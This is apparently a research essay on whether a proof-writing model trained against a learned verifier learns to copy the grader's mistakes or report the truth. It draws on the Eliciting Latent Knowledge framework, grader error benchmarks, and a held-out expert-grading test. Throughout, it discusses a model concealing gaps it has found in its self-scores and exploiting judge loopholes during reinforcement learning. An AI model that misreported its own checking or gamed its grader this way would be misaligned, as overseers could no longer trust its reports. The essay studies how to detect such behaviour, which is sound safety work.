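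The grader's ability also makes hidden knowledge less likely. Christiano and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that understand things people don't. DeepSeek's verifier is similar in ability to the generator, which starts each round as a copy of it. At that point, the generator's honest reading of a proof and a simulation of the verifier's reading are the same computation. They differ only when the generator learns to find gaps that the verifier misses, or uses something from its own working.

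For the same reason, simulation is easy. In the vault example, the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with it would reuse that model. They don't make this their main case, because blocking the reuse wouldn't stop a reporter from building its own simulator. The generator doesn't need to build one. Simulation might become harder later in a round, since a generator that had become better at checking proofs would also have to retain the older, weaker way of checking them. But the next generator starts from the next verifier, so the two ways of checking have only one round to diverge.

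### Three states behind the same score

Suppose the generator had written the proof with the bad symmetry step and given it a score of 1, with a critique reporting no errors. This could have happened in three ways.

In a case of concealed knowledge, the generator found the counterexample while checking but left it out of the self-analysis. In a case of surface prediction, it never tested the step and gave the proof a 1 because proofs with this layout, length and confident tone usually pass. In a case of a shared blind spot, it examined the symmetry claim and judged it valid, as the verifier did.

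| | Did the generator test the step? | Does it know of the gap? | What would correct the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed knowledge | Yes | Yes | A reward that doesn't penalise an honest report |
| Surface prediction | No | No | A reward that makes checking worthwhile |
| Shared blind spot | Yes | No | More skill at finding such gaps |

A model has latent knowledge of a gap in its proof only if it found the gap and its self-analysis leaves it out. The omission doesn't require an intention to deceive. The human simulator gives wrong answers because it doesn't use the predictor's model of the room, and a routine that ignores what the generator found earlier could likewise produce the self-analysis.

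A generator that predicts its grade from surface features is still mimicking the grader, but if it hasn't found the gap in its proof, no method of questioning could elicit it. Questioning may still be able to elicit that the generator skipped a check. DeepSeek's prompt asks for an explanation of why each doubtful step holds, so a generator that wrote the explanation without doing the check has misreported its own checking. When the generator and grader share a blind spot, there isn't even a misreport to elicit, because the wrong self-score is the generator's best judgment.

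The distinction matters for DeepSeek's early generator, which rated its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. A shared blind spot can't explain those errors, since the verifier found the flaws and the generator started from the verifier's weights. The lack of rigour Shao and colleagues describe fits a model that didn't check properly, but the generator may also have detected some of the flaws and rated the proofs correct anyway.

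A generator that at first finds a certain kind of gap but conceals it might also stop finding it as training continues, because looking for such gaps has no benefit if reporting them is never rewarded. The automatic labels could then teach the next verifier to accept the same gaps, and the next generator would miss them too. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. If it does, concealed knowledge would be easiest to detect early, before training has removed the ability to find the gaps.

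### Proposals for better labels

Christiano and colleagues judge a proposal by whether they can imagine any case, however unlikely, in which it would produce a human simulator. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited public proposals, received 197 and awarded 32 prizes. *ELK prize results* groups most of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeat them.

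One of the original proposals uses an operator who tries to fool other people and, knowing what happened, can label cases that an observer would get wrong. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates the best inference any human could make from the video. This reporter would check for all hundred weaknesses and match all the operator's labels, but it would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

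This counterexample is much weaker when the subject is a proof. Someone can insert an error into a sound proof and label the result with near certainty. A generator that learned to simulate the best possible human reading of a proof would be doing what its users want, because finding a gap needs no concept that mathematicians lack. A practical worry remains, because inserted errors may look different from the ones the generator makes by itself. The generator could then report inserted errors honestly but still copy the verifier on its own errors.

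Another proposal is to give the labellers AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues object that assistants able to explain everything a model has learned might need far more computation to train than the model itself. DeepSeek's automatic labelling is a modest version of such assistance, and it has a simpler limit, which is that it can't catch gaps that every analysis misses.

A related prize proposal would train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, so that it extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replies that it might extrapolate only to a somewhat better evaluator that still misses some tampering. The successive verifiers in DeepSeek's training are a similar series. A generator that learned to anticipate the next verifier would be more accurate than one that copied the current verifier, but it would keep any mistake that all the verifiers make.

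In the most speculative proposal, machines would search for the model of the world that makes the best predictions, and people would adopt it. This fails if the model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Proofs in prose largely avoid this problem, again because they already use human concepts.

### Penalties and consistency checks

Other proposals keep the same labels and penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity looks promising in the vault example because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. The penalty fails if the predictor is so large and strange that this conversion is more complicated than the model of the human. It would fail sooner for a proof model, which has already learned how the verifier reads proofs, so imitating the verifier adds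 little complexity. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights would discourage the generator from learning to see gaps that the verifier can't.

A penalty on computation has mixed effects. In the vault example, it favors the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over the simulator, which has to reason through the human's model to answer even a simple question. This advantage disappears if that reasoning is easy. Similarly, a generator that has already found a gap needs very little extra work to report it. But if it hasn't checked the proof, predicting the verdict from surface features is much quicker than checking, so a penalty on long self-analyses would encourage predicting instead.

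Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter that relies on the predictor's final output, the video, instead of the events that lead up to it. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal it, so what people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is. Similarly, if the proof verifier accepts nearly every appeal to symmetry, the generator can predict the verdict as soon as it writes the claim, before it has worked out whether the symmetry holds.

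Several prize entries proposed to penalise reporters whose internal workings help another model predict human beliefs. A simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its workings so that the other model couldn't use them. A more basic objection for proofs is that the penalty would also fall on honest generators, because the verifier is right about most proofs and an honest generator's checking therefore predicts the verifier's score very well.

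Another option is to reward the reporter for being useful to a second model. The counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its answers, for example in their phrasing. With proofs, the natural version would reward a self-analysis if it helped another model repair the proof. But if the same verifier judges the repair, fixing a gap it always misses doesn't improve the score.

Consistency checks carry over best. In the vault, people might compare two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and become suspicious if the reporter reports only the obvious tampering. Christiano and colleagues answer that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. That is harder in mathematics, because a false lemma is false wherever it appears. If the generator rejects a lemma when shown it alone but accepts it inside a polished proof, one of the two answers is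 wrong. The test would still miss a false lemma that the generator accepts both times.

The comparisons have to involve the same mathematics, not just similar wording. One prize proposal would penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. The Alignment Research Center points out that inserting the word "not" into an internal description is a small change with a large effect on its meaning. Changing one inequality sign in a proof has a similarly large effect on its honest score.

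For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They would not select reporters for agreement because, according to the prize results, this favours simulators if most reporters are simulators. Generators trained against one verifier could all agree on its mistakes, so a single low self-score deserves attention even when the others are all 1. Relying on a single report works only while reporters have no incentive to raise false alarms, and for proofs someone would have to filter out invented issues.

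Eliciting Latent Knowledge also proposes training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor can't reliably model what human evaluators can detect. A trainer could do something similar by replacing the verifier's score with an expert grade on a random sample of proofs. With DeepSeek's formula, a small sample wouldn't be enough. If the generator can predict that the verifier will always pass certain flawed proofs, honesty about them would earn more reward than dishonesty only if experts graded more than half of them, or if the trainer gave the expert-graded proofs much more weight. Grades used for training also can't serve as held-out evidence of what the generator has learned.

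## What mistakes do proof verifiers make, and could a model learn to predict them?

An average error rate doesn't show whether a generator could learn to recognise the flawed proofs that its verifier will pass. A verifier that passes 38% of flawed proofs might pass the same 38% every time, in which case a generator could learn which ones they are. Or it might pass each flawed proof on 38% of its readings, which would leave the generator no pattern to learn.

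### How often graders pass flawed proofs

The 38% comes from *QEDBENCH*, in which seven judge models and 48 experts scored more than 1,300 proofs of 272 university-level problems. The judges used a rubric for each problem, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

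A judge can match the experts' overall pass rate and still make many errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, but it failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. These rates mean that it was wrong on about 21% of the proofs, and that most of its errors cancelled out in the overall pass rate.

Kong and colleagues tested newer models without a reference solution or marking scheme, which is close to how DeepSeek's verifier works. Their overall score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. Five of the 11 models scored as follows on the 888 proofs:

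| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 |

These proofs were harder to grade than most, which raises the error rates. Kong and colleagues ran a smaller verifier several times on each candidate proof and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. This also removed flawed proofs that the verifier passed every time. Those proofs matter most for mimicry, so the benchmark may understate how consistent graders' mistakes are.

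Reference material can change the direction of a grader's errors as well as their size. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as logical gaps, misapplied theorems and computational slips in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error lowered the score under a 7-point marking scheme. Twenty models graded the resulting 48 solutions, a few of which had no errors, in at least one setting. The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without either. The expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.76.

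With the reference material, nearly all the models gave too many points on average. GPT-5 gave about 1 point too many and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4. Without the material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, went from 2.1 points too many to 2.5 too few, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went from too generous to somewhat too harsh. These results may be compatible with the seemingly opposite ones that Kong and colleagues found without reference material, because the scales differ. A judge that spots a planted error and has no marking scheme might deduct six points for a fault worth two, which would count as harsh on a 7-point scale but as a correct rejection in a pass-or-fail test.

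A verifier's overall tendency to grade too high or too low is fairly easy to train away. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic flawed proofs. When grading without reference material, the model went from 3.4 points too low on average to 0.2 points too high, but its agreement with the correct grades rose only from −0.11 to 0.06. DeepSeek trained its verifier on expert scores, so the verifier probably has little overall bias left. A generator would therefore have to learn which individual proofs the verifier grades incorrectly.

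### False steps and missing detail

Some of these errors are disputes about how much a proof has to spell out. Kong and colleagues label a proof incorrect even if its only defects are minor ones that an author could easily fix, such as a notation slip, so a model that overlooks the slip counts as having passed an invalid proof. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about detail. It often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors.

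The threshold in *QEDBENCH* has a similar effect. If an expert gives a proof 0.75 and a judge gives it 0.9, the judge has passed a proof that the expert failed, though they may disagree only about the importance of one step. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. *QEDBENCH* attributes this to steps in standard contour integrals that specialists accept without a derivation.

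An omission can still be fatal. One proof in the set from Kong and colleagues is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts called this a fatal error because the argument assumes the hardest part of what it has to prove, although the theorem is true and a lenient reader might call the existence of a minimum a technical detail. They also found an inconsistent sign convention in an earlier step and classed that as recoverable. The two faults differ in whether a competent reader could repair the proof at once, without a new argument.

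Under DeepSeek's rubric, missing detail mostly decides whether a proof scores 0.5 or 1. If the verifier gives a terse proof 1 and an expert would give it 0.5, an honest self-score of 0.5 lowers the generator's reward by 0.12, half as much as reporting a fatal gap that the verifier missed. An inflated score also does a reader less harm when only detail is missing. A generator that learns how much detail the verifier requires has learned to predict its grader, but like a student who learns how much working an examiner expects, it isn't hiding false mathematics. Evidence of harmful mimicry therefore has to come from proofs with a false step or a missing argument that the theorem depends on.

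### Do the same proofs fool a grader every time?

The best evidence on repeated readings comes from a verifier that Kong and colleagues trained. Unlike the models in the table, it had a reference solution. Training raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 77.0%. When they then had it read each proof eight times and accepted only proofs that passed every reading, the share rose to 85.0%.

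Of the invalid proofs, 15% passed all eight readings. If the misses had been random, the share would have been 0.23 to the eighth power, or less than one in 100,000. If the 77.0% reflects a typical single reading, all eight readings miss about two thirds of the proofs that a single reading misses. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the fraction is rough, but it is still far more than random error would produce. The verifier is wrong about those proofs nearly every time, so a model would be rewarded for copying its verdict.

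Ospanov and colleagues also found that repeated grading helped little. When the models had reference material, the most common of 16 grades agreed with the experts only about 5% better than a single grade did. This is weaker evidence of persistent error because they ran the models at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers similar.

Different models also tend to miss the same flaws. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap open-weight models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that already had human grades. The judges saw a reference solution and a general rubric, but not the marking scheme for each problem, and a grade of 6 or 7 out of 7 counted as a pass. When all three judges had to pass a proof, precision was 0.855, meaning that human graders had also passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs. When two votes were enough,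 precision fell to 0.744, but recall, the share of good proofs accepted, rose from 0.777 to 0.912.

Unanimity is a stricter rule and was bound to let fewer bad proofs through, so the number it still let through is more informative than the decrease. Human graders had failed 659 of the proofs, and Grayzel's precision and recall figures imply the counts below. The last column gives the expected count if the judges' mistakes were independent.

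| Who passed the proof | Failed proofs passed | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | |
| At least two of the three | 107 | 56 |
| All three | 45 | 3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strictest of the three, and both other judges also passed 45 of the 63 bad proofs that it passed.

Part of this overlap comes from the scoring scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 proofs had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge that considered such a proof mostly right had to round it down to 1 or up to 6. The other 13 are still well above the 3 expected for the whole set. Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier grades, and it agreed with the three judges on 10. Its decisions often depended on a specific technical question, such as whether a contestant may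 cite a classical theorem without proof, so some of the shared errors are disputes about detail.

A panel of different models wasn't much better than one model asked repeatedly. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on 200 proofs and required three passes, its agreement with the human pass-or-fail decisions rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%. Requiring a pass from each of three different models gave 90.2%. Repetition removes accidental passes, and most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the proof itself rather than the choice of judge.

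Errors shared across models make a verifier's mistakes easier to predict, because a generator doesn't need a detailed model of its own verifier. If most strong models accept a flawed proof, the verifier probably will too. But the generator may also miss the flaw, so while shared errors are good evidence that mistakes follow a pattern, they are weak evidence that the generator knows about the flaw and is concealing it.

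### What could a generator use to predict a mistake?

The field of mathematics is an obvious clue to whether a verifier will be too lenient or too strict. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. Some judges were too strict in complex analysis, as described above. A generator always has access to its problem's field, which would help it predict whether a verifier is likely to be lenient, but not which of two combinatorics proofs the verifier will accept.

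Formatting is a weaker predictor. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas, but the correlations were only 0.157 and 0.169, which means LaTeX use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either model's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation. A better verifier probably gives a model fewer surface cues like this to learn.

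The kind of flaw in a proof may be a more useful predictor. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted in the tests by Kong and colleagues, 66% had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims. Another 22% had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker model, accepted 251 invalid proofs, 61% with reasoning errors and 24% with structural errors. The similar mix suggests that the two models share a weakness, but it could also just reflect which flaws were most common in the test set. To predict which flaws a verifier will miss, a generator would need the miss rate for each kind, which these counts don't give.

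Graders also seem to apply a stable standard that instructions hardly change. *QEDBENCH* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its correlation with the experts' scores was 0.67 under this rubric and 0.69 under the ordinary one. This evidence is indirect, because two different sets of scores can correlate equally well with a third. If the standard is built in, though, a generator can learn it from past scores, and rewording the rubric would do little to make the verifier less predictable.

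Whether the generator can detect errors that the verifier misses depends partly on the generator's skill. Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems with how well they judged 91 proofs of the same problems. Proof-writing skill had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs for the right reasons, but only 0.214 with the overall grading score. The second correlation is low because models that wrote better proofs were often too strict when grading. GPT-5.5-xhigh, which wrote the best proofs, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this subset.

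These correlations come from comparing different models, not stages in one model's training. Still, they make it plausible that a generator gets better at spotting fatal gaps as its proofs improve, and so overtakes its verifier within a round. But the two skills are only loosely linked. GPT-5.5-xhigh rarely left structural errors in its own proofs, yet as a judge it missed such errors in 25 proofs.

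A verifier might also favour proofs that resemble its own, though the evidence for this in mathematics is weak so far. *QEDBENCH* found that, after controlling for proof quality and each judge's strictness, scores shifted by between −0.014 and +0.033 when the proof came from a model in the judge's own family. On a second benchmark, Grayzel found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter than the experts on proofs from all three generators but least strict on those from DeepSeek-R1. The sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. DeepSeek's generator and verifier are much more closely related than two models from one company, so these results may understate the effect between them.

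Researchers could test directly whether a judge's mistakes are predictable, because *QEDBENCH* has released its proofs, expert scores and judge logs. They could train a model on one judge's logs, give it held-out proofs that experts had failed, and have it predict from the text alone which ones the judge had passed. If the model did much better than a guess based on the proof's field, the judge's mistakes would be learnable from the text. Comparing it with a predictor trained on another judge's logs would show how many of these mistakes the two judges share.

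### Would training find the pattern?

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit a grader's flaw without explicitly predicting the grader's mistakes, once it produces the exploit often enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested a way to forecast when this happens. Its judges compared answers with a reference answer and had crude flaws. Some marked a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

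For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the starting model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. Before the main training, they fine-tuned the model to produce each pattern at a low, controlled rate. The model then began exploiting the judge in 12 of 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. For ten further runs, the team recorded its predictions beforehand and got the pattern right in nine.

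A gap in a proof is much subtler than a lone bracket, and the model in these experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. But exposure has a clear counterpart for proofs, which is the rate at which the generator writes a certain kind of gap without reporting it, multiplied by the rate at which the verifier passes that gap. Researchers would not have to plant the gaps, since models make reasoning errors on their own. When Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview write proofs, such errors accounted for 81 of its 177 failures.

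In the experiments with brackets, the first pattern took hold after roughly 230 to 800 rewarded responses. Suppose that one proof in 20 contains a particular kind of unreported gap and that the verifier passes 40% of those proofs. A batch of 2,048 proofs, the size NVIDIA used, would then contain about 41 rewarded examples, so 6 to 20 batches would supply as many as the bracket patterns needed. This estimate is rough because repeating a fixed string is easy to learn, whereas a generator that still reports the gaps its verifier catches has to distinguish them from the gaps the verifier misses.

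Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group, so the training algorithm reinforced it strongly. Hard problems are also where a proof generator most often leaves gaps it can't repair.

Exposure predicted only the first pattern to take hold. In six runs a second pattern emerged later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group follow the first pattern, a response gains an advantage only if the judge accepts it more reliably than that pattern. If proof training works the same way, a generator might start with gaps that the verifier usually misses and gradually move to gaps that the verifier always misses.

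## How can held-out human grading tell the two apart?

If training did push a generator towards gaps that its verifier always misses, the training logs would look excellent, because the verifier would accept the proofs, the self-scores would match the verifier's verdicts, and the reward would rise. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a verifier's scores alone, however many are collected, cannot guarantee that such errors are detected, so judgments of correctness have to come from another source.

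### What the training record leaves open

Suppose a problem has two candidate proofs, A and B, and the verifier accepts both. Three of the possibilities are:

| | Proof A | Proof B | Verifier's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | Sound | Sound | 1 and 1 |
| Case 2 | Sound | Has a gap | 1 and 1 |
| Case 3 | Has a gap | Sound | 1 and 1 |

In all three cases, the verifier returns the same scores, so the algorithm makes the same updates and the model then writes the same proofs. Moya and colleagues derive their Propositions 4.1 to 4.3 from this.

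A monitor that uses only the training record can't detect accepted errors, because it raises the alarm equally often in cases 1 and 2. It also can't identify the flawed proof, even given that exactly one of the two has a gap, because its verdict on A is the same in cases 2 and 3 and so is wrong in one of them. A developer can't use the record to train against flawed proofs without risking training against sound ones, because training should make B less likely in case 2 and A less likely in case 3, and the developer can't tell which case applies.

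Keeping the model close to an earlier reference model doesn't solve this problem. In one of their examples, the verifier accepts both a correct and an incorrect response, and the model now favours the correct one more than the reference model did. A penalty that restores the reference model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities then makes the incorrect response more likely.

These proofs assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. DeepSeek's verifier changes between rounds and presumably rejects some sound proofs, but it stays fixed within each round. Moya and colleagues also point out that allowing a verifier to reject some correct responses only adds possible cases, so the indistinguishable ones remain.

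Their analysis doesn't include self-scores, but the argument extends to them because every part of the generator's reward in DeepSeek's formula depends on the text the generator wrote and the verifier's output. If the generator gives proof B a 0, the record contains that 0 in all three cases.

The propositions rule out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of correct and incorrect responses, but they don't rule out success on a particular task. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude some of those patterns. Mathematics provides such knowledge, since the text of B determines whether B has a gap. The generator has some of this knowledge from its earlier training, so when it scores an accepted proof 0, it may have found a real error. Only a judgment from outside the loop can establish that it has. Moya and colleagues call such judgments audits and use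 them to correct the training, but audits can also serve purely as a measurement.

### Three scores for each proof

The tester gives the generator new problems and records three numbers for each proof: the verifier's score s, the generator's self-score s′ and an expert grade t. Neither the proofs nor the graders should have been involved in training. If the experts whose scores trained the verifier also grade the test, a kind of gap they habitually overlook might lower neither s nor t, and the flawed proof would not show up as a disagreement between the two.

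For s, the tester should take the verifier's median score over many readings, since that is the self-score the reward favours. If every score is simply 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, there are eight combinations:

| Expert t | Verifier s | Self-score s′ | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | All three accept the proof |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The generator alone reports a fault |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All three reject the proof |
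| 0 | 0 | 1 | The generator alone passes a flawed proof |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The generator reports a gap that the verifier missed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The generator passes the missed gap too |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The generator stands by a sound proof that the verifier rejects |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The generator rejects the sound proof too |

Truth-tracking predicts that s′ will equal t, and mimicry predicts that it will equal s. In the top four rows s and t are the same, so the predictions coincide. A generator that passes a flawed proof when the verifier and the expert both reject it has made a mistake, but the mistake counts equally against both hypotheses. Only the bottom four rows, the disagreement set, can separate them. There the self-score has to side with either the verifier or the expert, which gives a natural measure:

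siding rate = (proofs with s ≠ t and s′ = s) / (proofs with s ≠ t)

With flawless expert grades, the rate is 0 for a perfect truth-tracker and 1 for a perfect mimic.

Overall agreement with the verifier is a poor substitute for this measure. If the verifier errs on 8% of proofs, it agrees 92% of the time with both a perfect truth-tracker and a mimic that mispredicts 8% of its verdicts.

The rate at which a model copies the verifier's errors should be reported separately for missed gaps and invented issues. DeepSeek's formula rewards copying the verifier's leniency more than copying its strictness, so a model might copy nearly all of the missed gaps and almost none of the invented issues. A combined rate would then mostly reflect how many errors of each kind were in the sample.

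DeepSeek's scale also has a middle score of 0.5. The clearest cases are proofs where one of s and t is 0 and the other is 1. A self-score of 0.5 on such a proof is equally far from both, so the tester should count these scores separately. Disagreements between 0.5 and 1 are mostly about detail and provide little evidence.

### Expert errors and sample size

Even a small rate of expert error can distort the siding rate substantially. Suppose the tester collects 1,000 proofs, the verifier is wrong on 8% of them, and a single expert is independently wrong on 5%. The verifier errs on 80 proofs, and the expert grades 76 of those correctly. The verifier is right about the other 920, but the expert errs on 46 of them. The two therefore disagree on 122 proofs, and the expert is wrong on 46 of these. A perfect truth-tracker scores all 122 correctly, so it sides with the verifier on those 46, and its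 siding rate is 38%.

A generator that copied half of the verifier's errors and was otherwise perfect would have a rate of 69%, which a reader could mistake for near-total mimicry. The distortion also grows as verifiers improve. A verifier that erred on only 2% of proofs would disagree with the expert 68 times, 49 of them because the expert was wrong, and a perfect truth-tracker would agree with the verifier in 72% of those cases.

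An expert error rate of 5% is realistic for competition problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it. The judges marked more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges each, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies that p is about 5%.

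GPT-5's verdicts matched the judges' on 90.8% of proofs. If the judges were wrong on 5% of proofs, and their errors were independent of GPT-5's, then GPT-5 was also wrong on only about 5%, and about half of its apparent errors were the judges' mistakes.

A second grader helps a lot. In the simplest arrangement, two experts grade every proof and a third decides when they differ. A cheaper one has a single expert grade everything, and calls in a second, and if necessary a third, only when the first grade differs from the verifier's score. For the same 1,000 proofs, with every expert independently wrong 5% of the time, the expected results are:

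| Arrangement | Grades needed | Disagreements left | Of which expert errors | Siding rate of a perfect truth-tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert | 1,000 | 122 | 46 | 38% |
| Two experts for every proof, a third for ties | 2,095 | 86 | 7 | 8% |
| Further experts only for disagreements with the verifier | 1,170 | 80 | 4 or 5 | 6% |

If later graders see only the proofs on which the verifier and the first expert disagree, nobody rechecks the flawed proofs that both passed, and these may have the subtlest gaps in the sample. The later graders could also guess that a proof is disputed, so the tester should mix in some undisputed ones.

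Even with perfect grades, a siding rate near one half measured on 80 disagreements would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% between two separate samples, the tester would need about 390 disagreements in each, or nearly 5,000 proofs per sample. Each sample would be about the size of the whole Open Proof Corpus, which took its judges four weeks. The experts for *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours on its university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

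The number falls if both models score the same proofs. The tester can also look for likely disagreements, for instance by giving experts the proofs that the training verifier passes and other verifiers reject. This finds more verifier errors per hour of expert time, but it leaves out proofs with gaps that every verifier misses, so part of the sample should still be random.

### Settling the expert grade

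Experts agree less often on a finer scale. The two experts who independently graded the 48 olympiad solutions for Ospanov and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.76, but they gave the same grade out of 7 to only 58% of the solutions. Their grades were within one point on 85% of the solutions and within two on 94%, so they differed by more than two points on about three solutions.

Most of those differences wouldn't affect a pass-or-fail test, because only a difference that crosses the pass mark changes t. The choice of pass mark therefore deserves some care. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote down which omissions a correct proof may contain, then refined the rules after a pilot phase in which judges graded about 300 proofs, a third of them twice.

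Marking schemes built around a reference solution can undervalue proofs that take a different route. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts who reviewed marking schemes written by a language model complained that these usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution and overlooked progress by other routes. Under such a scheme, a generator that correctly trusted an unusual argument could appear to overclaim. *QEDBENCH* told its graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its route, and a test of self-scores should do the same.

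Research-level problems are harder still to grade. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several evaluators independently grade answers to 43 research-level questions, giving 144 pairs of grades to compare. Evaluators agreed on whether the end result was correct 93.7% of the time, but on whether the answer contained incorrect logic only 66.7% of the time. If those disagreements came from independent errors, each evaluator would be wrong about the logic 21% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong 11% of the time. If the verifier erred on 8% of proofs, most of its disagreements with the majority would then be the experts' errors. This calculation probably overstates the experts' error rate, since evaluators may have agreed that an answer was flawed and differed only over what to call the flaw. But for now, competition and textbook problems suit this test better.

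It is also better to settle a disputed grade by checking specific steps than by voting. Each expert can mark the step they consider false, as the graders for *QEDBENCH* did, and the others can then check that step. An expert who sees a valid counterexample will usually concede. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements between their judges arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented. If only one of three experts spots a subtle gap, a vote would pass the flawed proof. Checking the marked step also reduces the problem of correlated errors, since a well-hidden gap is likely to fool several experts. If the experts still disagree, the proof should be removed from the disagreement set. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and the judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

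Graders must settle t before they see s, s′ or either critique. An expert who has read a confident self-analysis may check the proof less carefully, which would make the generator seem more truthful than it is. An expert who has read the verifier's critique may adopt its mistakes, and the affected proofs would then drop out of the disagreement set.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, most human judges worked with a list of possible problems that the model o4-mini had produced for each proof, without a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and more accurate, and their rate of agreement with o4-mini as a judge didn't change significantly once they had them. Dekoninck and colleagues still withheld the lists in experiments where a model's judgment decided which proofs to select. It is safer to withhold them here too, because the test depends on the rare proofs that the human and the model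 grade differently, and a shift in how humans grade those proofs might not show up in the average rate of agreement.

For the same reason, a more accurate automatic grader can't replace the experts. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average grades that correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans verify individual grades, and the siding rate depends on those.

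### Holding the difficulty constant

Shared blind spots can also produce a high siding rate on missed gaps, because these gaps are mostly hard to see. The tester can use the gaps that the verifier catches as a rough baseline. A generator that overlooks 30% of those will probably overlook more than 30% of the harder ones, even without mimicry. The tester can't tell how many more from this comparison, and so needs others in which the difficulty stays the same.

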